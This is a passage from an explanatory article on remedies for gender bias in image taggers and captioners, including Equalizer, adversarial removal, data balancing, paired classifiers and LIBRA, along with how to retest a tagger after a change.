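Bhargava argued that Equalizer's losses encourage the model to look at the person but do not guarantee it. The 2019 proposal divides the work between two programs:

1. Replace the gender words in the training captions with neutral ones, and train a captioner on the result. It learns to write "a person riding a bike".
2. Train a separate classifier to predict gender from a part of the picture that contains only the person. It can also answer that the gender is unclear.
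3. Run both programs on a new picture, and put the classifier's answer into the neutral caption.

The classifier's input leaves out most of the scene, so a kitchen in the background cannot affect the gender word. Because the captioner learns no gender words, "man" cannot lead it to add a suit and tie. Bhargava reports that the classifiers identified gender much more accurately than a captioner that used the full picture. On pictures chosen to contradict the usual pairings of gender and activity, the combined system did better than a popular captioner.

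Bhargava tried cutting out the person with a rectangle and with an outline of the body. A rectangle around a snowboarder will often include the snowboard, so the classifier can still use it as a cue, while an outline excludes it. Neither method removes hair or clothing, so a classifier could still call a short-haired woman "man", and without the scene it might depend on such features even more. Separation therefore addresses stereotypes about places, objects and activities better than stereotypes about how men and women look.

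The classifier also needs reliable labels. Bhargava found a COCO picture of a snowboarder whose gender was impossible to see. Two annotators had described a woman, two a man and one "a snowboarder". A classifier trained on such guesses will learn to assign a gender even when the picture doesn't show one. Because the classifier is a separate program, though, a developer can train it on other pictures with better labels, replace it or switch it off. Switching it off leaves a captioner that writes only gender-neutral descriptions, so one system could serve both users who want gender words and users who don't.

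### When correcting the gender word changes the other words

A remedy for group tags can make other words more stereotyped. Wang and Russakovsky noticed this in some of Equalizer's captions. For one picture, the standard captioner described a man standing in the water with a baby elephant, while Equalizer described "a woman in a bikini". For another, the standard captioner described a man at a banana market, and Equalizer described a woman in a red dress holding an umbrella. Equalizer corrected the gender in both captions but added errors that fit a stereotype about women.

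These are selected examples. Burns and colleagues had looked at captions from the same models and found that usually only the word for the person changed. To find out whether the side effect was general, Nair and colleagues compared NIC, a standard captioner, with and without Equalizer, using their DBAC measure for captions:

| Captioner | T→A | A→T |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | 27.4 | −43.7 |
| NIC with Equalizer | 25.5 | −8.9 |

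T→A fell slightly, as intended. A→T rose by almost 35 points, which means that the objects in the captions became more closely tied to gender. The score is still negative, so Equalizer's captions were less biased than the human ones by this measure. Under the formula, the score of −43.7 for NIC, the standard captioner, means that its captions had about 39% of the bias in the human captions. Equalizer's had about 84%.

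By the same calculation, T→A is about 76% above the human captions for NIC and 69% above them with Equalizer. That is a small improvement for a model that misgendered far fewer women in the original test. Both results can be right, because DBAC does not count wrong gender words, and a correct gender word can still help its classifier guess the object. Captions that mention more objects could also explain part of the rise in A→T.

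A likely explanation is that captioners choose each word based on the words before it. Equalizer trains the model to write "woman" more confidently when an image shows a woman, and that word could then lead more often to "dress" or "umbrella". Bhargava's neutral captioner avoids this because it doesn't use gender words.

A tagger that scores each tag separately has no such sequence of words, so the side effect may be weaker there. It could still occur, because if retraining teaches a network to detect gender more clearly, the part that scores "nurse" can also use the features it learns for "woman". A developer who retrains a tagger to improve its gender tags should therefore measure A→T before and after, as well as counting gender errors. Later methods such as LIBRA try to reduce the bias in both directions at once.

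## Correcting role tags when the group is never named

Deleting "man" and "woman" from a tagger's vocabulary does not stop it from tagging female doctors "nurse". Their pictures still show long hair, which the network can still use to score "nurse". In the earlier example, the tagger would still apply "nurse" to 50 of 200 female doctors and 10 of 200 male doctors.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested how much it helps to remove gender from a model's output. They trained one model to predict gender along with the objects in COCO pictures, and another to predict only the objects. They then trained a program, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from each model's output. Random guesses would be right half the time. The attacker was right 73.2% of the time with the first model and 70.5% with the second, so removing gender made little difference.

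Some of this comes from the pictures themselves. COCO's pictures of plates, for example, show more women than men, and an attacker given only the correct object labels predicts gender correctly 67.7% of the time. Random mistakes should make the labels less revealing, and when the researchers added enough of them to make the labels as inaccurate as the second model, the attacker's accuracy fell to 60.5%. Its accuracy with the second model's output was 9.9 points higher. The researchers count that difference as bias amplification, which is a different measure from A→T. The 9.9 points may be somewhat too high, because the attacker received detailed scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the data.

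### How much of a picture reveals gender

If the features are the problem, a developer might try to hide gender from the network. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* examined how much of a picture would have to be removed to do this. The researchers trained a classifier to tell pictures labelled "female" from those labelled "male", then repeated the training and testing with parts of the pictures removed.

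They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simple meaning. Pick one picture with each label at random, and the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives the "female" picture the higher score for "female". Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. These are some of the results for COCO:

| What the classifier could see | AUC |
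|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| Everything except the face | 92.0% |
| The background and the person's blacked-out shape | 79.6% |
| A list of the labelled objects, with no picture | 75.4% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| Only the picture's average colour | 58.0% |

The last classifier used only three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers suggest that it succeeded because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Such cues also exist outside COCO. On Open Images, the AUC was 63.1% with a rectangle over the person and 59.1% from average colour.

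A network can therefore still detect gender when people are covered, but a tagger may not use all these cues. The researchers trained their classifier to look for gender, whereas training a tagger to find nurses encourages it to use the colour of a room only if that helps to find nurses. An AUC of 58% is also weak, since the classifier would rank 42 of every 100 pairs the wrong way round. The researchers point out that AUC does not measure fairness and that a gender cue need not cause harm.

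They also examined a method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that blacks out whatever reveals gender while trying to keep the objects recognisable. Only 23.2% of the pixels it removed were on people, and the rest were in the scene. They conclude that hiding gender is largely infeasible because it destroys information that a tagger needs.

The 76.8% is a share of pixels, however, and the scene fills most of a picture. People labelled female take up about 18% of the picture on average, and people labelled male about 13%. If we assume 15% for everyone, the 20% or so of the background that the method removed is about 17% of the whole picture. The pixels it removed from people must then amount to about 5% of the picture, or roughly a third of the area that people occupy. By this rough estimate, the method concentrated on people but also removed a fifth of the background.

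### Balancing the training pictures

If women and men appeared equally often as nurses in the training pictures, gender would seem not to help predict the job. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried this with COCO's objects, discarding pictures until each object appeared about equally often with men and women. This cut the collection from 22,826 pictures to 6,156.

The attacker could then infer almost nothing about gender from the correct labels, guessing right only 53.2% of the time. It still guessed right 63.2% of the time from the model's output, and amplification was 10.4 points, slightly more than before. Amplification also rose slightly in imSitu, the collection of activities, from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

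The researchers blame cues that nobody labelled, like the hairnets in the earlier cooking example. Suppose children appear in many cooking pictures, so a model learns to treat them as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women in the rest of the collection, the model will wrongly add "cooking" to more pictures of women.

Balancing still helped somewhat. The attacker's success rate using the model's output fell by 7 points in COCO and 2 in imSitu, although the model's lower accuracy may explain part of the drop. In the earlier doctor-and-nurse experiment, adding pictures of female doctors and male nurses shifted the classifier's attention from faces to coats and stethoscopes. The COCO team instead discarded most of its pictures, and its model lost a lot of accuracy. Collecting more pictures of male nurses is the better way to balance a skewed "nurse" tag.

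An easier option is oversampling, which shows the network the rare pictures more often. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared oversampling with other remedies on CelebA, a collection of faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling". They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model ranks pictures that deserve a tag above those that don't, and weighted it to count men and women equally. Oversampling raised the score from 74.7 to 77.6, the highest of any remedy they tried.

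In another test, where the rare pictures were few and looked very different from the rest, repeating them lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6% because the network memorised them. The doctor-and-nurse collection had 18 male nurses and 232 female ones, so a developer would have to show each male nurse about 13 times as often to balance the two groups. The network might learn to recognise those 18 men instead of learning what male nurses have in common.

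### Training the network to hide gender

Adversarial removal tries to take gender out of the network's image features. It trains two programs against each other. A critic tries to guess the person's gender from the features, while the tagger learns to apply correct tags and make the critic fail:

tagger's loss = tagging error − λ × critic's error

The number λ sets how much tagging accuracy the developer will trade for hiding gender. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* compares this method with simpler ones on COCO, using F1 scores to measure accuracy:

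| Remedy | Attacker correct | Amplification, in points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Balance the pictures | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| Black out faces | 69.5% | 9.3 | 51.8 |
| Black out people | 65.7% | 6.0 | 48.7 |
| Adversarial removal from the picture | 68.5% | 8.0 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial removal from late features | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| Balance, then remove from late features | 54.9% | 2.5 | 39.0 |

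Removing gender from the network's late features halved amplification and lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. On imSitu, it cut amplification from 20.5 to 6.6 points and lowered F1 by 2.3 points. Blacking out people reduced amplification less and lowered F1 more, partly because it can also cover the objects they are holding.

These results temper the pessimistic conclusion of *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, because a network's tags can become less stereotyped before it loses every trace of gender. The 76.8% figure also describes removal from the picture, which worked less well than removal from late features, so we can infer little from it about what the better method removes. Still, the attacker was right almost 65% of the time after removal from late features, so much of the information remained.

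*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, however, reports that adversarial training on CelebA lowered the precision score from 74.7 to 71.9 and raised amplification, by the 2017 measure, from 0.010 to 0.019. The paper attributes this to redundant encoding, which means that other information can stand in for the hidden attribute. In its example, a bank that hides an applicant's gender can still infer from her past work as a nurse that she is probably a woman, but it needs her employment history to judge the loan.

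The same problem affects a tagger that recognises nurses. If 93% of the nurses in its training pictures are women, a nurse's uniform is a strong clue to gender, so the critic will penalise the tagger for using the uniform, even though it should use it to recognise nurses. This is a reason to add pictures of male nurses before trying adversarial removal. The overlap between clues to gender and evidence for a tag may also explain why the method reduced performance more on CelebA. A banana looks the same whoever holds it, but gender and attributes such as baldness are visible in the same small area of a face.

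### A separate classifier for each group

A developer can use gender during training, rather than hide it, to stop it from influencing the tags. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* proposes a network that computes one set of image features and passes them to two classifiers, one trained only on pictures of women and the other only on pictures of men.

The doctor-and-nurse pictures show why this could help. Of the 287 women, 232 are nurses. A classifier trained only on the pictures of women cannot use gender to tell nurses from doctors, so it has to rely on something else, such as a uniform. Hair could still mislead it if the nurses and doctors in those pictures wear their hair differently.

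Nurses appear in 81% of the women's classifier's pictures and 8% of the men's, and each classifier will also learn its own rate. If the tagger used only the classifier for the person's own gender, these rates would bring the stereotype back. The researchers therefore add the scores of both classifiers for every picture, which also means the finished tagger does not need information about anyone's gender.

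They first tried the method on an artificial problem with ten kinds of object. In training, 95% of the pictures of five kinds were in colour, and 95% of the pictures of the other five were in grey. A standard network reached 88.5% accuracy on a balanced test, and the paired classifiers reached 92.0%. Using colour as a shortcut harmed the standard network so much that a network trained only on grey pictures recognised colour ones better.

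On CelebA, the paired classifiers raised the precision score from 74.7 to 76.3. Using only the classifier for the person's own gender lowered it to 73.8. The paired classifiers improved results for 24 of the 34 attributes tested, including every attribute for which at least 80% of the training examples showed one gender. For less skewed attributes, the gain was sometimes too small to offset the effect of training each classifier on fewer pictures.

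This limits the method for rare combinations. The men's classifier would have only 18 nurses to learn from, and a developer who also wanted to separate people by race and age would soon run out of examples. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that remedies for bias lose much of their effect when training data are scarce.

### Changing the captions or the pictures

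Another way to intervene is to change the captions that models learn from. Cabello and colleagues trained three families of vision-language models for one more pass through part of their training data, replacing words such as "woman" with "person" and "sister" with "sibling". They gradually raised the share of neutral captions from 15% to 100% so that the models would not forget what they had learned.

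After the extra training, one version of LXMERT, an older model, filled in a missing gender word with a neutral one about 37% of the time, up from 20%. Its T→A score moved from −0.036 to −0.001, so it reproduced the pattern in the data almost exactly instead of weakening it. After further training for particular uses, most of the models also had smaller differences in accuracy between pictures of men, women and people of unstated gender. Overall accuracy changed little on most tasks.

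The effect on A→T, the direction closer to role tags, was inconsistent. On one set of questions about pictures, the score fell for a version of ALBEF and rose for BLIP. This is probably because neutral captions don't change the pictures. If the caption "a woman working as a nurse" becomes "a person working as a nurse", the word "nurse" is still paired with a picture of a person with long hair.

A developer can instead change the pictures by adding counterfactual training images. For each picture of a female doctor, a generator could make a version that looks male, and the developer would label both "doctor". The features that the generator changed would then no longer help to predict the job. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, say that this kind of training needs carefully chosen data and a lot of computing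 power. The generator may also change more than it should, as mentioned earlier. If a developer edits only the pictures of doctors, the network might learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of a doctor.

### Correcting a vision-language model as it answers

Xiao and colleagues avoid both the retraining and the image editing by making the change inside the model. Their method works in four steps:

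1. Collect the model's internal numbers for face pictures with gender labels, and find the direction in which the numbers for women and men differ.
2. When a new picture arrives, shift its numbers along that direction, so that the model also processes a version of the person with a different apparent gender.
3. Find the layer at which the two versions disagree most about the next word.
4. Combine their predictions at that layer, giving more weight to the more confident one.

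The method reduced gender bias in questions about occupations by an average of 61%, and racial bias in occupations, descriptions and character traits by 48%. In descriptions of people at work, the gender difference in stereotyped words fell by 38%. The model's general abilities changed little. For race, the method needs an extra version of the person for every other racial group, so each answer takes more computing.

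A smaller difference between groups does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 for a female doctor and 0.4 for the same person with a male appearance. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 0.65, whichever version is the original. A model that had tagged the woman "nurse" and the man "doctor" would now tag both "nurse". The bias score would be perfect, but both tags would be wrong, when before only the woman's was.

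Some remedies for vision-language models address only the group words. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 synthetic pictures of each gender to find the part of a model's internal numbers that varies with gender. It then removes that part when a picture does not make the person's gender clear. For a skateboarder of unclear gender, it changes "young man" to "person", but it leaves the caption unchanged when the person is clearly a woman. This suits the snowboarder problem but would not help a female doctor tagged "nurse" if her gender is easy to see, because the method deliberately skips such pictures.

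A remedy may work on one model but not another. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* swapped the gender word in questions about pictures and found that the vision layers carried about 30% of the effect in LLaVA-1.5 but 44% to 48% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Changing only the visual features could leave a stereotype in the language layers.

### LIBRA and deliberately biased captions

The remedies so far mostly target one direction of bias. Captioners need correction in both, because a method that improves the gender word can make the other words more stereotyped, as Equalizer did. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) present LIBRA, a system that rewrites a captioner's output. They deliberately added stereotypes to human captions and trained LIBRA to undo them.

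They made the biased captions in two ways. To imitate the scene's influence on the gender word, they trained a classifier to predict gender from the rest of the caption. Where the prediction was wrong, they changed the gender word to match it. A caption about a woman in a tie, for instance, could become one about a man. To imitate the gender word's influence on the rest of the caption, they hid 15% of the other words and used a language model to fill the gaps. They kept the result only if it made the person's gender easier to predict, as when a new caption placed a woman in a kitchen. Some training captions combined the two changes.

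LIBRA then learned to recover the original caption from the picture and the biased version. The researchers hid a fifth of the words in its input so that it had to use the picture. Once trained, it can correct any captioner's output without retraining that captioner.

The researchers tested it on nine captioners. They used LIC, the earlier measure of how far a caption's other words give away gender, and the share of captions with the wrong gender. Higher scores are worse on both. Five of the results were:

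| Captioner | LIC before | LIC after | Wrong gender before | Wrong gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 | −0.3 | 23.6% | 5.7% |
| UpDn | 4.7 | 1.5 | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Transformer | 5.4 | 2.3 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| OSCAR | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| GRIT | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.5% | 4.1% |

LIC fell for all nine captioners, so the words other than gender became less stereotyped. Gender errors fell for the seven less accurate captioners and rose for the two more accurate ones, OSCAR and GRIT. After correction, all nine had error rates between 3.9% and 5.7%, which suggests that LIBRA largely replaces the captioner's gender prediction with its own.

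A stereotyped guess counts as correct if it matches the label, so OSCAR does not deserve full credit for its lower error rate. In one picture, a skateboarder was too hard to see for anyone to judge gender. OSCAR wrote "man", apparently because of the skateboard, and matched the label, while LIBRA wrote "girl". "Person" would have been a better answer than either.

In a comparison on a version of NIC, Equalizer cut gender errors from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8. LIBRA cut errors to 5.1% and LIC to 0.4. The deliberate bias in LIBRA's training seems to help. When the researchers trained the same rewriting program on captions with random changes, UpDn's LIC fell to 2.2 instead of 1.5, and its gender errors rose slightly to 5.9%.

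LIBRA lowers some standard quality scores because they measure how closely a caption resembles human ones. In one case, it changed a man "standing" by a truck to a man "posing". Both words fit the picture, but COCO's annotators mostly used "posing" for women, so the caption's similarity score dropped sharply. Its score rose on a measure that compares the caption directly with the picture. A developer who judged LIBRA by similarity to human captions would mark it down for dropping the annotators' habits.

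The method needs gender words both to make the biased captions and to select them. A developer whose system writes only "person" would need gender labels from another source to build the training captions. Hirota and colleagues also expect the method to be difficult to apply to race, which captions seldom mention directly.

### Dropping a tag or forcing equal rates

Two blunter remedies need no retraining. A developer can drop a role tag or require the tagger to apply it to every group at the same rate.

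Dropping a tag works well for labels such as "criminal" and "beautiful", because no picture can show that they are correct, so users lose little reliable information. Dropping "nurse" would lose more useful information. The hospital photo library described earlier has 250 nurses and 350 doctors, and its imperfect tagger wrongly applied "nurse" to 40 female doctors. If the tagger made no mistakes on the men, dropping the tag would remove those 40 errors but also 210 correct tags, and nobody could search the library for nurses.

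A broader tag, such as "medical worker", would still be somewhat useful and would remove the distinction that the tagger gets wrong. It would not help a female visitor whom the tagger mistakes for staff. The developer could instead keep "nurse" but apply it only when the image shows a uniform or a task, which requires a reliable way to detect either one.

Requiring a tagger to label women and men as nurses at equal rates can make it less accurate. In the same library, 200 of the 300 women and 50 of the 300 men are nurses. If the rates must be equal and the total number of "nurse" tags stays at 250, even a perfect tagger would have to tag 125 women and 125 men. At least 75 female nurses would lose a correct tag, and at least 75 male doctors would gain a wrong one.

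The new tags would also hide that the hospital's nurses are mostly women and its doctors mostly men. Katzman and colleagues call this kind of result a form of erasure, because it denies the part that group membership plays in people's lives. Their example is a rule that Black and white football players must receive similar tags. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that treating groups identically can remove differences that a system should recognise.

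Equal rates make more sense when the pictures show the same thing. The members of Congress in the earlier study all had the same job, so there was no good reason for women to receive fewer occupation tags than men. Equal rates can also work as a stopgap for a tag like "beautiful", which has no correct answer, although dropping the tag is simpler. For "nurse", a developer should aim for equal error rates, which allow for a real difference in who does the job.

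### Retesting after a change

Any of these remedies can move an error to another group or another tag. Suppose a developer retrains the "nurse" tagger and tests both versions on 200 people of each kind:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female doctors tagged "nurse" | 50 | 20 |
| Male doctors tagged "nurse" | 10 | 18 |
| Female nurses not tagged "nurse" | 20 | 60 |
| Male nurses not tagged "nurse" | 70 | 62 |
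| All errors | 150 | 160 |

Among doctors, the gap between women and men has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 1. But the tagger now misses three times as many female nurses, and it makes more mistakes overall. A tester who looked only at doctors would approve it. Image generators have a similar problem. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* notes that many corrected generators have trouble producing a male doctor even when the prompt asks for one.

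A retest that covers both kinds of tag could follow these steps:

1. Set aside test pictures that played no part in choosing the remedy, and use them for both versions.
2. Adjust the new version's score threshold so that it applies "nurse" about as often as the old one. Otherwise, a tagger that simply uses the word less will seem to have improved.
3. Measure both error rates for role tags in each group, then repeat the hair test. If longer hair used to raise the risk of "nurse" by 25 points and now raises it by 2, the network has mostly stopped using hair. If women still receive more wrong tags, look for another feature, such as make-up.
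4. Measure the group tags again by scene, including how often the tagger withholds them. If the vocabulary has none, check that an update has not added any, including words such as "waitress" that imply a group.
5. Check tags that the remedy was not meant to affect, such as "bowl".
6. Train each version several times and compare the ranges of the results.

The fourth step matters most after adversarial removal in a tagger that also names gender. If the role and gender tags use the same image features, hiding the person's gender to correct "nurse" leaves the tagger with less evidence from the person for choosing "man" or "woman". It may then rely more on other objects in the image, such as a snowboard.

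It is also worth using more than one measure of bias. The 2017 remedy, which adjusted a model's predictions, reduced amplification on the measure its inventors had proposed. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it with their attacker, amplification was 13.2 points with the remedy and 12.9 without it. The adjustment had corrected the totals used in the first measure, but the model's output still revealed gender as much as before.
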